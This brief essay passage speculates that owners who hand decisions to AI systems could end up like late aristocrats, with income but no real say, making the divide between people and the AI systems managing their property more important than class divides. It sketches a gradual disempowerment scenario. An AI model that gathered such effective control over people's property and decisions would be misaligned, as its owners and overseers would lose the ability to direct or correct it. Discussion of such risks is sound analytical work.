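The owners' position might not last either. Shareholders already leave most decisions to managers, and owners who left those decisions to AI could become like the later aristocrats, with a good income and no real say. The division between human classes would then matter less than the division between people and the systems that managed their property.
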